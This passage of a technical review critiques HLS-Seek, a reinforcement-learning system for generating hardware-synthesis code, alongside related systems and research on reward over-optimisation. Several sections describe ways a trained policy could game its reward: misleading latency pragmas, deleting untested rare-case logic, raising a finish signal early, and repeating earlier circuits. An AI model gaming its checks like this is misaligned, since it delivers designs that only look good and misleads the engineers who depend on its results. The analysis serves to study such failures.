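The 73 hours also exclude the synthesis behind the comparator's training data, which probably covers around 30,000 designs and would take about 500 hours of tool time at one minute each. A full training run with real synthesis would need at most 50,000 tool runs, so an engineer who had to build the dataset from scratch would save far less time than the factor of 8.5 suggests. However, much of this synthesis may already have been done for ForgeHLS, and the same data could serve several training runs. Offline synthesis can also run on many machines at once, whereas a training step has to wait for its rewards.

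### The reward curve

The rise in the quality reward from about 0.2 to about 0.5 could come entirely from a growing share of working candidates if candidates compete only within their group and failures count as 0. The policy would also have had to start with much lower pass rates on its training kernels than on the test kernels and end close to 100%. A reward of 0.2 corresponds to a pass rate of about 30%, but Zou and colleagues measured pass rates of 66.7% on ForgeHLS and 50.7% on HLS-Eval for the supervised model, which would give a starting reward of 0.35 or 0.28. After GRPO, a pass rate of 71.3% would give only 0.36.

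That could have happened. During GRPO, each output is limited to 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, so a long answer may stop before the code is complete. The policy could have learned to avoid this, and it trained on each kernel about 12 times. But Zou and colleagues don't report the pass rate during training.

Zou and colleagues don't mention a fixed set of opponents, and without one the rise may not be a sign of progress. They also don't say whether the curve covers training kernels or held-out ones. The system retrains the comparator every 100 steps on new synthesis results, so early and late rewards come from different versions of it.

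### The failed DPO baseline

Preference data can also train a policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of outputs and makes the chosen output $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected one $y_l$. For each pair, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

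$\beta$ again controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its reference. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

Zou and colleagues built the DPO pairs from the same 1,013 applications they used for GRPO. For each application, they used the design with the lowest latency as the chosen example and the design with the highest as the rejected one. The loss stayed around 0.693 and the quality reward at about 0.2. They conclude that designs with different pragmas differ in too few tokens for preference learning to tell them apart.

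This explanation is doubtful. The loss depends on the probability of the whole output, so a change at one token is enough to reduce it. If two designs differ only in an unrolling factor and $\beta$ is 0.1, doubling the odds of the better factor would lower the loss to 0.659. A loss stuck at 0.693 means the policy had hardly changed, which could easily happen if the learning rate was too low. Zou and colleagues don't report the learning rate or $\beta$ for this run.

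The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because DPO had about 1,000 pairs, one per application, while GRPO scored 50,000 candidates that the policy itself had written. Because the pairs reflect latency alone, even a successful DPO run would have learned to ignore resource use. The comparator separates designs from the same applications with over 99% accuracy, so the text contains enough information to tell them apart. This DPO run failed, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether DPO can work for hardware.

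### Other ways to reward hardware quality

Three other projects train models with GRPO or a close variant but measure hardware quality differently. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) runs real synthesis tools during training. *AutoC2V* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts the synthesis results instead. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) rewards a circuit for what it adds to a set of earlier ones. All three systems write Verilog, so their scores aren't directly comparable with HLS-Seek's.

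| Work | What the quality reward measures | Source of the measurement | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Chance of beating the other working candidates | Comparator, with some real synthesis | 73 hours of GRPO on two H200 GPUs |
| Chen and colleagues | Power, delay and area relative to a reference design | Real synthesis | 13 hours on four A100 GPUs |
| Lyu and colleagues | Latency and resource use relative to a version without pragmas | Five regression models | 1.5 days of GRPO on 32 A800 GPUs |
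| Takeshita and colleagues | New trade-offs added to earlier circuits | Real synthesis | Up to 15,000 steps on four H200 GPUs, with no time given |

#### Synthesis in the loop

ChipSeek's training took less time than HLS-Seek's, even though it ran real synthesis. Its tools, Yosys and OpenROAD, start from Verilog and skip the translation from C. Chen and colleagues ran many tool jobs in parallel and stopped evaluating a candidate as soon as it failed a check, which reduced the time spent on rewards by 93.5%. They still list the computation needed for repeated tool calls as a limitation. Zou and colleagues don't say how many synthesis jobs they ran at once, so their 180 seconds per step may be partly due to their setup.

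ChipSeek calculates separate rewards for power, delay and area by dividing the reference design's value by the candidate's, so a circuit with half the reference's delay gets a delay reward of 2. It normalises each reward within the group before adding the weighted advantages, so the quality weight still has an effect when all the candidates pass. HLS-Seek adds the rewards before normalising, which cancels out its quality weight in that case.

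Chen and colleagues also report the ablation missing for HLS-Seek. They measure quality by the product of area, delay and power relative to the reference, where lower is better. Removing the hardware-quality reward raised this product from 0.81 to 1.91, while the share of working code fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The quality reward therefore improved the hardware as intended, at least when real tools provided it.

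Chen and colleagues also tested their model based on Qwen2.5-Coder after supervised training alone, which raised pass@5 from 53.1% to 68.5% but worsened the average product from 1.04 to 1.31. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@5 to 84.1% and lowered the product to 0.88. Each average covers only the tasks that the model solved, so part of the change may come from differences in which tasks those were. The gains persisted with other tools and manufacturing libraries. The product was still 0.81 when they synthesised the designs with a commercial tool instead of Yosys, which suggests that the policy hadn't merely learned the quirks of one tool.

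#### Predicted ratios

AutoC2V translates C++ into Verilog and, like HLS-Seek, avoids synthesis during reinforcement learning. Its predictor scores one candidate at a time. Lyu and colleagues synthesised 34,078 designs from 201 pieces of code and trained five regression models, one for each measure of quality. Each predicts the logarithm of a candidate's result relative to a baseline, the same code without performance pragmas. If $\rho$ is the candidate's latency divided by the baseline's, the latency score is approximately

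$$U_{\text{lat}} = \sigma(-2\log\rho) = \frac{1}{1+\rho^2}$$

A circuit as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes half as long scores 0.8, and one that takes twice as long scores 0.2. The score has the same form as a Bradley-Terry probability of beating the baseline. Because the baseline is fixed, the average score can rise as circuits improve, whereas the average win rate within a group can't. The resource score works the same way. When a prompt asks for low latency, the latency score gets 80% of the weight and the resource score gets 20%, so the designer sets the trade-off explicitly.

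Lyu and colleagues tested the predictor on working circuits that the final policy had written for benchmark kernels. The typical error for latency was about 14%, and the predictions explained at least 98% of the variation in every measure. This is stronger evidence than HLS-Seek's accuracy on designs from a search, because the test used the policy's own outputs. But latency ratios vary widely between kernels, and a predictor that captures those differences may still misorder four similar candidates for one kernel. The test also excluded failed outputs and outputs from earlier in training.

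AutoC2V gives no reward to a candidate that fails its tests. When Lyu and colleagues removed this rule, 27.1% of the policy's outputs worked, compared with 66.9% with the rule and 22.0% before reinforcement learning. The working circuits also had a lower latency-oriented score, 0.65 instead of 0.74. These results suggest that HLS-Seek is right to exclude failed candidates from the comparisons.

#### Rewarding a set of trade-offs

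All these rewards favour one kind of trade-off, or one for each type of prompt. Takeshita and colleagues want a policy that offers designers several trade-offs. Their policy writes circuits one after another, and each prompt includes the earlier circuits and their measurements. A working circuit gets 1 point plus its hypervolume contribution, which is how much it enlarges the region of results that the set of circuits dominates.

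When speed and compactness are the only scores, this region is an area. Suppose the set contains one circuit that matches the reference on both, so its scores are (1, 1) and it covers an area of 1. A new circuit that is twice as fast and twice as large has scores of (2, 0.5) and adds an area of 0.5. A copy of the first circuit adds nothing. If the reward were the product of the two scores, the new circuit and the copy would both receive a reward of 1.

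Takeshita and colleagues found that policies trained with such a product often repeated earlier circuits, frequently producing only one distinct circuit in a series. They call this reward hacking, because repeating a good circuit earns full reward but gives the designer nothing new. After ten circuits per problem, their smaller policy covered 32.4% of the region reached by the best circuits from all the models, compared with 21.6% for a policy trained identically except for using the product reward. The larger policy covered 43.2%, compared with 32.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero, but the interval for the smaller policy runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

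The advantage shrinks with more sampling. Across 30 combined series from the larger model, the version without this training covered about as much as the trained one. The reward mainly helps a designer who wants a few varied circuits quickly.

HLS-Seek's comparator also gives each design a single score, so it cannot reward a group for containing both a fast circuit and a small one. The policy's prompt does not include earlier circuits, which removes the easiest way to repeat them. But the win rate does not reward variety, and the policy's final designs heavily favour speed.

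#### Using feedback for one design at a time

Abdollahi and colleagues object to training a general policy on synthesis results because the policy keeps changing and soon stops writing the kinds of designs that the old results describe. HLS-Seek partly addresses this problem by retraining the comparator on its fallback results. PRISM uses its reward model only to choose which designs to synthesise, so overrating a design wastes a tool run, whereas in HLS-Seek the same error can change the policy.

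*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses real synthesis despite the computation it requires, and trains a separate policy for each design. Each run evaluates up to 1,600 candidates for a single circuit, with 16 at each of 100 steps. On a benchmark of 49 designs, this reduced the product of area, delay and power by an average of 65.1% relative to human-written references, compared with 26.1% for the best earlier system, which used a different language model. This training makes sense for a circuit that a manufacturer will produce in large numbers, but it must be repeated for every new design. Even this reward fails to reflect speed on a few designs, for which the timing tool reports a delay of zero.

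## Where synthesis measures differ from the hardware that results

Even when HLS-Seek runs the real synthesis tool, Vitis HLS, the result is an estimate of the circuit's speed and size, made before the circuit exists in detail. Logic synthesis then maps the design onto the chip's components and simplifies the logic. Place and route assigns each component a position and connects them with wires. After that, an engineer can load the design onto a board and time it.

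| Stage | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A guess at which design has the better HLS report | Anything missing from the training labels |
| HLS report | Estimated cycles, resources and clock period | Stalls, later simplification of the logic, wiring |
| Logic synthesis | Resource counts after simplification, first timing figures | The actual delay in the wires |
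| Place and route | Final resource counts, timing with wires, estimated power | Waiting for memory outside the chip |
| Board | Measured time and power | Other boards and workloads |

The comparator's accuracy of over 99% measures only its agreement with the HLS report, the first step in this chain. Lyu and colleagues start from better measurements, because they count cycles in a simulation of the finished Verilog and take resource use from logic synthesis. They say they have not yet evaluated results after place and route.

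### Cycle counts

The cycle count is one of the more reliable figures in an HLS report, at least for simple kernels. *Predicting Post-Route Quality of Results Estimates for HLS Designs using Machine Learning* (Goswami and Bhatia, 2022) treats it as correct. *LAAFD* (2026), which uses language-model agents to write FPGA designs, describes the HLS tool's latency estimates as accurate for loops with a known number of iterations. But the tool misses the delay between loops that run at the same time and pass data to one another, so its total for such designs can be slightly too low.

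The error is much larger when one part of a circuit has to wait for another. *OmniSim* (2025) explains that the HLS report comes from a fixed schedule, which doesn't capture behaviour that depends on what happens while the circuit runs. *Rapid Cycle-Accurate Simulator for High-Level Synthesis* (2018) compares the reports of Vivado HLS, the predecessor of Vitis HLS, with simulations of the generated hardware:

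| Design | Cycles in the HLS report | Cycles in simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stencil | 524,299 | 524,309 | about 0% |
| MD_sim | 10,498 | 12,089 | −13% |
| Toy_mpath | 2,000,016 | 4,500,010 | −56% |
| Matrix multiplication | 131,075 | 330,006 | −60% |

The stencil design had large enough queues between its parts. The other three designs were given queues that hold only one or two items, which often filled up or ran empty and stalled the circuit. The test therefore shows how large the error can get, not its usual size.

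This error can reverse a label. Suppose an engineer synthesises the matrix multiplication with short queues and then with long ones. If the reported latency is 131,075 cycles for both, the version with short queues dominates because it uses less memory. But in simulation that version takes 2.5 times as long as reported, while the version with long queues may come close to its estimate.

A policy could also lower the reported latency without changing the circuit. If a loop's number of iterations depends on the input, the tool can't calculate the loop's latency, so programmers can supply an expected count in a pragma that affects only the report. If the pragma gives 10 iterations for a loop that usually runs 1,000 times, the kernel would look about a hundred times as fast as it is. Fallback synthesis wouldn't catch this, because the tool relies on the supplied count. Zou and colleagues don't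 report any such case or mention a check for it. Their search varied other pragmas, so the comparator may never have learned to reward low counts.

On a real board, memory outside the chip adds further delays. *RealProbe* (2025) describes a tool that measures designs while they run on an FPGA. For matrix multiplication, the measured cycle counts differed from the simulated ones by up to 42.2% on one board and 61.6% on another, mainly because of heavy memory traffic. In another design, the slowest part of the code was different in the HLS report, the simulation and the board measurements, so an engineer who relied on the report would have optimised the wrong part.

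These errors don't always change which design is better. In *RealProbe*'s tests, pragmas had little effect on the gap between simulation and board, so two versions of a kernel with similar memory traffic will probably rank the same in both. In *HLStrans*, the reports for two versions of a nearest-neighbour kernel show 2,097,324 and 508,479 cycles, or about 7.0 and 1.7 milliseconds at the target clock. *HLStrans* puts their full runtimes in deployment at roughly 17 and 3.2 milliseconds. The cycle counts understate both runtimes by about half, but the faster version still has the lower count.

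### Resource counts

Errors in resource use are much larger. *Pyramid* (Mohammadi Makrani, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019) took 90 designs, including image-processing, cryptography and machine-learning kernels, through the full process on three FPGAs. The HLS reports had a root-mean-square error of 97.5% for resources and 22.9% for timing. This measure gives extra weight to the largest errors, so a few very bad estimates may account for much of the 97.5%.

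Goswami and Bhatia also included versions with different pragmas, which is closer to the comparator's task. They generated about 400 versions of each of ten designs and compared the HLS reports with the results after place and route. The average error was 392% for lookup tables and 100% for the clock period. For the designs without pragmas, the tool overestimated lookup tables by up to 300% and the clock period by up to 128%. They describe its estimates for DSPs and block RAMs as fairly correct. Both studies used older versions of the tool (2017.2 and 2019.1), while HLS-Seek uses 2023.1, so the errors may have changed.

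A large error doesn't necessarily affect the comparator. If the report overstated the size of every version of a kernel by the same factor of five, the labels would stay the same. They change only if the error varies between versions.

*Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. Coding agents optimised six kernels, and the paper compares the area in the HLS report with the area from a logic synthesis tool for custom chips. The table shows the correlations and what they would imply for pairs of designs. If the two area figures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, they put a random pair of designs in the same order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

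| Kernel | Correlation | Pairs in the same order, if normal |
|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.992 | 96% |
| KMP | 0.964 | 91% |
| NW | 0.859 | 83% |
| AES | 0.757 | 77% |
| DES | 0.603 | 71% |
| PRESENT | 0.277 | 59% |

The percentages are rough because real areas are unlikely to be normally distributed. But even for the best kernel, the HLS report and logic synthesis would order about 4% of pairs differently, while the comparator and the HLS report differ on less than 1%. A more accurate comparator would therefore barely improve the ranking by actual area. *Agent Factories* attributes the weak correlations to designs with more memory blocks. This is a concern for HLS because splitting arrays across memories is a common way to speed up a kernel.

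Later stages can also replace one type of component with another. *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (2018) reports that the estimated and final DSP counts differed for numbers wider than 24 bits, because the later tools used lookup tables and flip-flops in place of some DSPs. A design could therefore dominate another in the HLS report but not on the chip, if this substitution left it with fewer DSPs and more lookup tables.

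### Clock frequency and power

HLS-Seek measures speed in cycles, but running time is the number of cycles multiplied by the clock period, as *AnyHLS* (2020) sets out. Suppose design A takes 100 cycles and design B takes 80. At a clock period of 10 nanoseconds, A finishes in 1,000 nanoseconds and B in 800. But if B's slowest path needs 13 nanoseconds, B needs a slower clock and takes 1,040 nanoseconds, so A is faster.

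Large designs are more likely to need a slower clock. In the particle-physics study, a neural network was designed for a clock period of 5 nanoseconds but needed 8 nanoseconds after implementation. Networks that filled more of the chip needed larger increases in the clock period. This matters for HLS-Seek because its policy often saves cycles by building larger circuits.

*High-Level Synthesis of Digital Circuits from Template Haskell and SDF-AP* (2025) compares Vitis HLS with a new tool on a dot product. Most of the Vitis designs reached a higher clock frequency, but they needed so many more cycles that their latency in nanoseconds was 14 times as high on average.

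In HLS-Seek's main comparison on fgnn_linear, its design takes 116 cycles and GPT-5.1's takes 169. HLS-Seek's design is therefore faster only if its clock period is less than 1.46 times that of GPT-5.1's design. If the clock periods were 16 nanoseconds for HLS-Seek and 10 for GPT-5.1, the same ratio as in the particle-physics case, HLS-Seek's design would take 1.86 microseconds and GPT-5.1's would take 1.69.

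That is probably too pessimistic. Lyu and colleagues used the same chip and the same 10-nanosecond target, and all their clocked designs met it after logic synthesis with at least 1.6 nanoseconds to spare. Goswami and Bhatia found that wiring adds about 1.5 nanoseconds on their FPGA. With that delay added, even the slowest of Lyu's clocked designs would still meet the target, though only just. HLS-Seek's designs may therefore run at 10 nanoseconds. But a cycle count at a fixed clock doesn't show whether a circuit could run much faster. If GPT-5.1's smaller design could run at 6 nanoseconds, it would finish in 1.01 microseconds, compared with 1.16 for HLS-Seek's.

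The HLS report includes an estimated clock period, which *Rule-Guided and Trajectory-Aware Repair for LLM-Based HLS Generation* (2026) lists next to the cycle count. In one of its examples, a repaired design uses 273 lookup tables instead of 2,171 and has an estimated clock period of 1.36 nanoseconds instead of 1.89. HLS-Seek's labels would reflect only the reduction in size. Zou and colleagues could have added the estimate without extra tool runs, although the errors above suggest it is unreliable.

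Even place and route doesn't give a definitive clock frequency. Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues explain that Vivado, the tool that implements the design, only reports whether it met the frequency the engineer requested. They tried 128 requested frequencies for one encryption circuit. A binary search, the usual shortcut, found 346 MHz, but the circuit could run at 389 MHz. Vivado also has 25 preset optimisation strategies, and each can give a different result.

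HLS-Seek's five measures do not include power. More hardware usually draws more power, but size and speed don't fully determine it. In one of Abdollahi and colleagues' results, a rewritten shifter has the same area and delay as the original but uses 12% less power. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) compares reference designs on an FPGA with generated circuits that passed a functional-equivalence check. The generated circuits for a cipher differed in resource use and power, depending on which language model wrote them.

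The energy used for one task is power multiplied by time. HLS-Seek's fgnn_linear design takes about 31% less time than GPT-5.1's at the same clock, so it saves energy only if it draws less than 1.46 times as much power. It could easily exceed that limit because it uses 54 times as many DSPs and 24 times as many lookup tables, but Zou and colleagues don't report power for either design.

Predictors can be trained on post-implementation results. *Intelligent4DSE* (2025) trains a graph-based model on results that include clock period and power, and its average error is 7.5% for clock period and 10.0% for power. Comparison labels could come from the same kind of data, but this would require running place and route on every training design. Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues needed three months on ten servers to produce 2,700 samples, partly because they also searched for each design's highest clock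 frequency.

### How the label becomes a preference

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide which trade-offs are worthwhile. The full figures for fgnn_linear show what HLS-Seek's partial credit for speed can reward:

| Design | Latency (cycles) | LUT | FF | DSP | BRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLS-Seek | 116 | 67,419 | 90,762 | 648 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 169 | 2,864 | 5,730 | 12 | 0 |

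If a system has to answer one request as quickly as possible and the chip is otherwise empty, HLS-Seek's design is the better choice. It uses only around 5% of the roughly 1.3 million lookup tables on the chip in Zou and colleagues' tests. But if many independent inputs are waiting, 15 copies of GPT-5.1's design would fit into the same hardware and process about ten times as many inputs per second, if memory could supply the data fast enough.

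Lyu and colleagues' scores show how much this choice matters. Their resource score gives DSPs a weight of 35%, block RAMs and lookup tables 25% each, and flip-flops 15%. It also caps extreme ratios at about 12 to 1. The latency-oriented score weights speed over resources by 80 to 20, and the resource-oriented score reverses those weights. Applying both to HLS-Seek's designs, with GPT-5.1's design as the baseline at 0.5, gives the following results:

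| Kernel | Latency-oriented score | Resource-oriented score |
|---|---|---|
| fgnn_linear | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| seidel_2d | 0.37 | 0.51 |

For fgnn_linear, HLS-Seek's design is slightly better if speed matters most but much worse if size does. The cap favours HLS-Seek here because its design exceeds a ratio of 12 on three of the four resources.

The kernel seidel_2d shows the opposite pattern. HLS-Seek's design takes 1,099,761 cycles, 45% more than GPT-5.1's 758,521, but it is smaller, with 1,367 lookup tables instead of 1,732 and 829 flip-flops instead of 1,222. The two designs tie on the other two measures. Under HLS-Seek's rule, GPT-5.1's design is equal or better. Gai and colleagues' model reduced the kernel to 61,073 cycles with a larger circuit, so a much faster design was possible.

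The two kernels point to different kinds of failure. On fgnn_linear, a comparator that favoured HLS-Seek's design would be predicting its labels correctly, so if the engineer wanted a small circuit, the fault would lie in the labels. More training data would only make the comparator better at predicting those labels. Running the real tool wouldn't help either, because HLS-Seek would still compare designs on the same five measures.

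On seidel_2d, the policy produced a slow design even though the labels favour speed. The comparator may have overrated that design, a prediction error that more synthesis results could correct. Or the comparator may have been accurate and the policy never found a faster version. Zou and colleagues don't publish the comparator's scores for these designs. Scoring the two designs for each kernel would take only a few seconds and would separate a prediction error from the other explanations.

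### Passing tests as a proxy for correct behaviour

HLS-Seek's correctness reward depends on tests, which cover only some possible inputs. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ input pairs, far too many to try. If a design gives a wrong answer for one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time.

The quality reward can make this problem worse. Logic that handles a rare case takes up space and may slow the circuit down. If no test covers that case, a policy that removes the logic still passes the tests and gets a higher quality reward. The comparator's ranking would be accurate, because the new design would be smaller and faster.

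HLS-Seek's tests also run the C code as ordinary software, not the circuit built from it. *OmniSim* points out that such a run ignores how the hardware behaves, and that the synthesis step doesn't check whether the circuit is correct. A C compiler ignores HLS pragmas, so a harmful pragma can't make the tests fail. For instance, one pragma marks a loop's iterations as independent. If they aren't, the synthesis tool may overlap iterations that should run in order, and the circuit can compute wrong results. The C code would still pass, and the synthesis report would show a lower latency. Zou and colleagues report no such case, but their reward wouldn't detect one.

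Simulating the generated hardware with the same tests would catch many of these errors. Lyu and colleagues do this during training, since their policy writes Verilog. They send each test input to the simulated circuit, wait for its finish signal and compare the outputs with those of the original C++ program. This also guards against a simple way to game the latency measurement, which runs from the start signal to the finish signal. A circuit that raised the finish signal too early would look faster, but its outputs would probably be wrong when the test read them.

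GPT-5.5 helped write the training tests, which include boundary cases such as zeros and the largest and smallest signed numbers. The tests for each piece of code stay the same throughout training, so the policy could learn to pass them and still fail on some other inputs. Lyu and colleagues measured the final pass rate on different kernels with separate tests, so overfitting to the training tests can't explain that result.

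PRISM, the system from Abdollahi and colleagues, relies on tests even more directly. It uses one rewriting prompt to have the language model narrow internal signals where the tests show this is safe, and another to have it remove unused signals and unreachable branches while preserving the test outputs. PRISM counts a candidate as equivalent if the candidate's outputs match the original's on the tests. Abdollahi and colleagues don't report a formal equivalence check, which would prove that two circuits agree on every input.

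Some of PRISM's savings are large enough to need checking. The area of a fixed-point adder falls by 93%, from 546.63 to 37.89 square micrometres, and the area of a fixed-point subtractor falls by 96%. The original designs may have been very wasteful, or the rewrites may have removed behaviour that the tests don't cover. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and they contain no evidence that either circuit lost a function.

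Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to write tests for ChipSeek's training designs and kept only the pairs in which the design passed its tests. This filter removes tests that wrongly reject a correct design, but it can't identify tests that accept a faulty one. Even a test that checks nothing would pass the filter. To measure this weakness, an engineer could insert known faults into correct designs, such as a missing overflow check or a signal that is one bit too narrow, and count how many the tests catch.

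## How optimisation widens the gap between proxy and true quality

The errors described so far, in the labels, the synthesis reports and the tests, exist before reinforcement learning starts. Training increases their effect because it raises the policy's proxy score partly by finding better designs and partly by finding designs that the proxy overrates.

### Selection favours lucky errors

Suppose a candidate's proxy score $U$ is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the average true quality of candidates that score $u$ is

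$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X)}\,u$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (A different Gao wrote the tournament analysis of GRPO.) If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a candidate 2 units above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 unit above average in true quality, and the other unit is error. If the error has a third of the variance of quality, the expected gain in true quality is 1.5 units.

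The proxy in this example is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all candidates. They average more than zero only among candidates with high scores. The table shows what happens when someone picks the candidate with the highest proxy score, with quality and error each having a standard deviation of 1:

| Candidates to choose from | Proxy score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
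|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between score and quality grows from 0.73 to 2.72, but quality still rises, so this effect can't cause over-optimisation by itself. Researchers call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every output doesn't slow the gain in quality.

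### When more selection lowers quality

Now suppose the comparator scores most designs perfectly but adds 10 to one design in a thousand, because it misreads some coding pattern. Designs with the pattern are no better or worse than the rest. An engineer accepts only designs whose proxy score is above a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Accepted designs with the pattern | Average true quality of accepted designs |
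|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 helps, but raising it to 4 removes almost all of the gain. Only about one ordinary design in 32,000 scores above 4, while almost every design with the pattern does.

With a fixed error of 10, quality would recover at cutoffs well above 10, because even designs with the pattern would have to be good to pass. A heavy-tailed error prevents that recovery. The probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so there is always a reasonable chance of a still larger error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of accepted candidates falls back to the overall average as the cutoff rises. If the error is independent and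 its tail is light enough, average quality keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model, and the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences and found no scores extreme enough to cause the problem. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

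Light tails in the proxy's error don't guarantee safety if the error depends on true quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for candidates more than 1 unit from the average, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. It is unbiased at every level of quality, but very good candidates are so rare that a high cutoff mostly selects middling ones with large positive errors. The average quality of accepted candidates is about 0.74 at a cutoff of 1 and 0.32 at a cutoff of 4. As the cutoff rises further, the average approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the middling candidates need the smallest errors to pass. If the normal error were independent of quality, the average would rise without limit.

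A reward model's errors can also change when the policy starts to write unfamiliar outputs. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy could then raise its score by apologising in every answer, without becoming more useful.

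### The gold-model experiments

Measuring over-optimisation takes a lot of human labels, because someone has to judge the policy's outputs at many points. Gao and colleagues avoided this by letting a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people. Their experiment works as follows:

1. A policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labels the one it scores higher as better. This gives 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they keep for testing.
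2. They train proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimise against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
4. They score the resulting answers with the gold model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, it computes the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using natural logarithms, which gives 0.64 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. For reinforcement learning, it estimates the divergence during training.

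The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fit the gold score's gain over the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means that optimisation improves true quality more at first, and a larger $b$ means that the improvement stops sooner.

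The best-of-n curve has slope $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where it equals $a^2/(4b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At twice that distance, $d = 4$, the gain is back to zero.

The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting this to zero gives

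$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d \approx 2.72$. It then declines more slowly than for best-of-n, reaching zero only at $e$ times the peak distance, here about 7.39.

Gao and colleagues chose the curves for their fit to the data rather than from theory. Still, the best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

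The same value of $d$ represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to reach a given proxy score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

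Gold scores vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. One prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy scores a sponge highest, and its gold score is 0.48. Among 100, the top answer is a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer is a pothole, whose gold score is slightly higher than the sponge's. A few examples therefore can't show whether a policy has passed its peak.

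#### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies can be optimised further before true quality starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same across proxy sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A small change in $b$ can move the peak a long way, because $b$ is in the exponent of the formula for the peak's KL divergence. If $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

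More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher score. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score, the study's measure of true quality, peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about larger policies.

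The gold model is a proxy for human judgement, so the experiments capture only part of the problem. In circuit design, the equivalent would be measuring the gap between a comparator and the synthesis report but not the gap between the report and the finished circuit. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble human judges, in which case real over-optimisation could look different.

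### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

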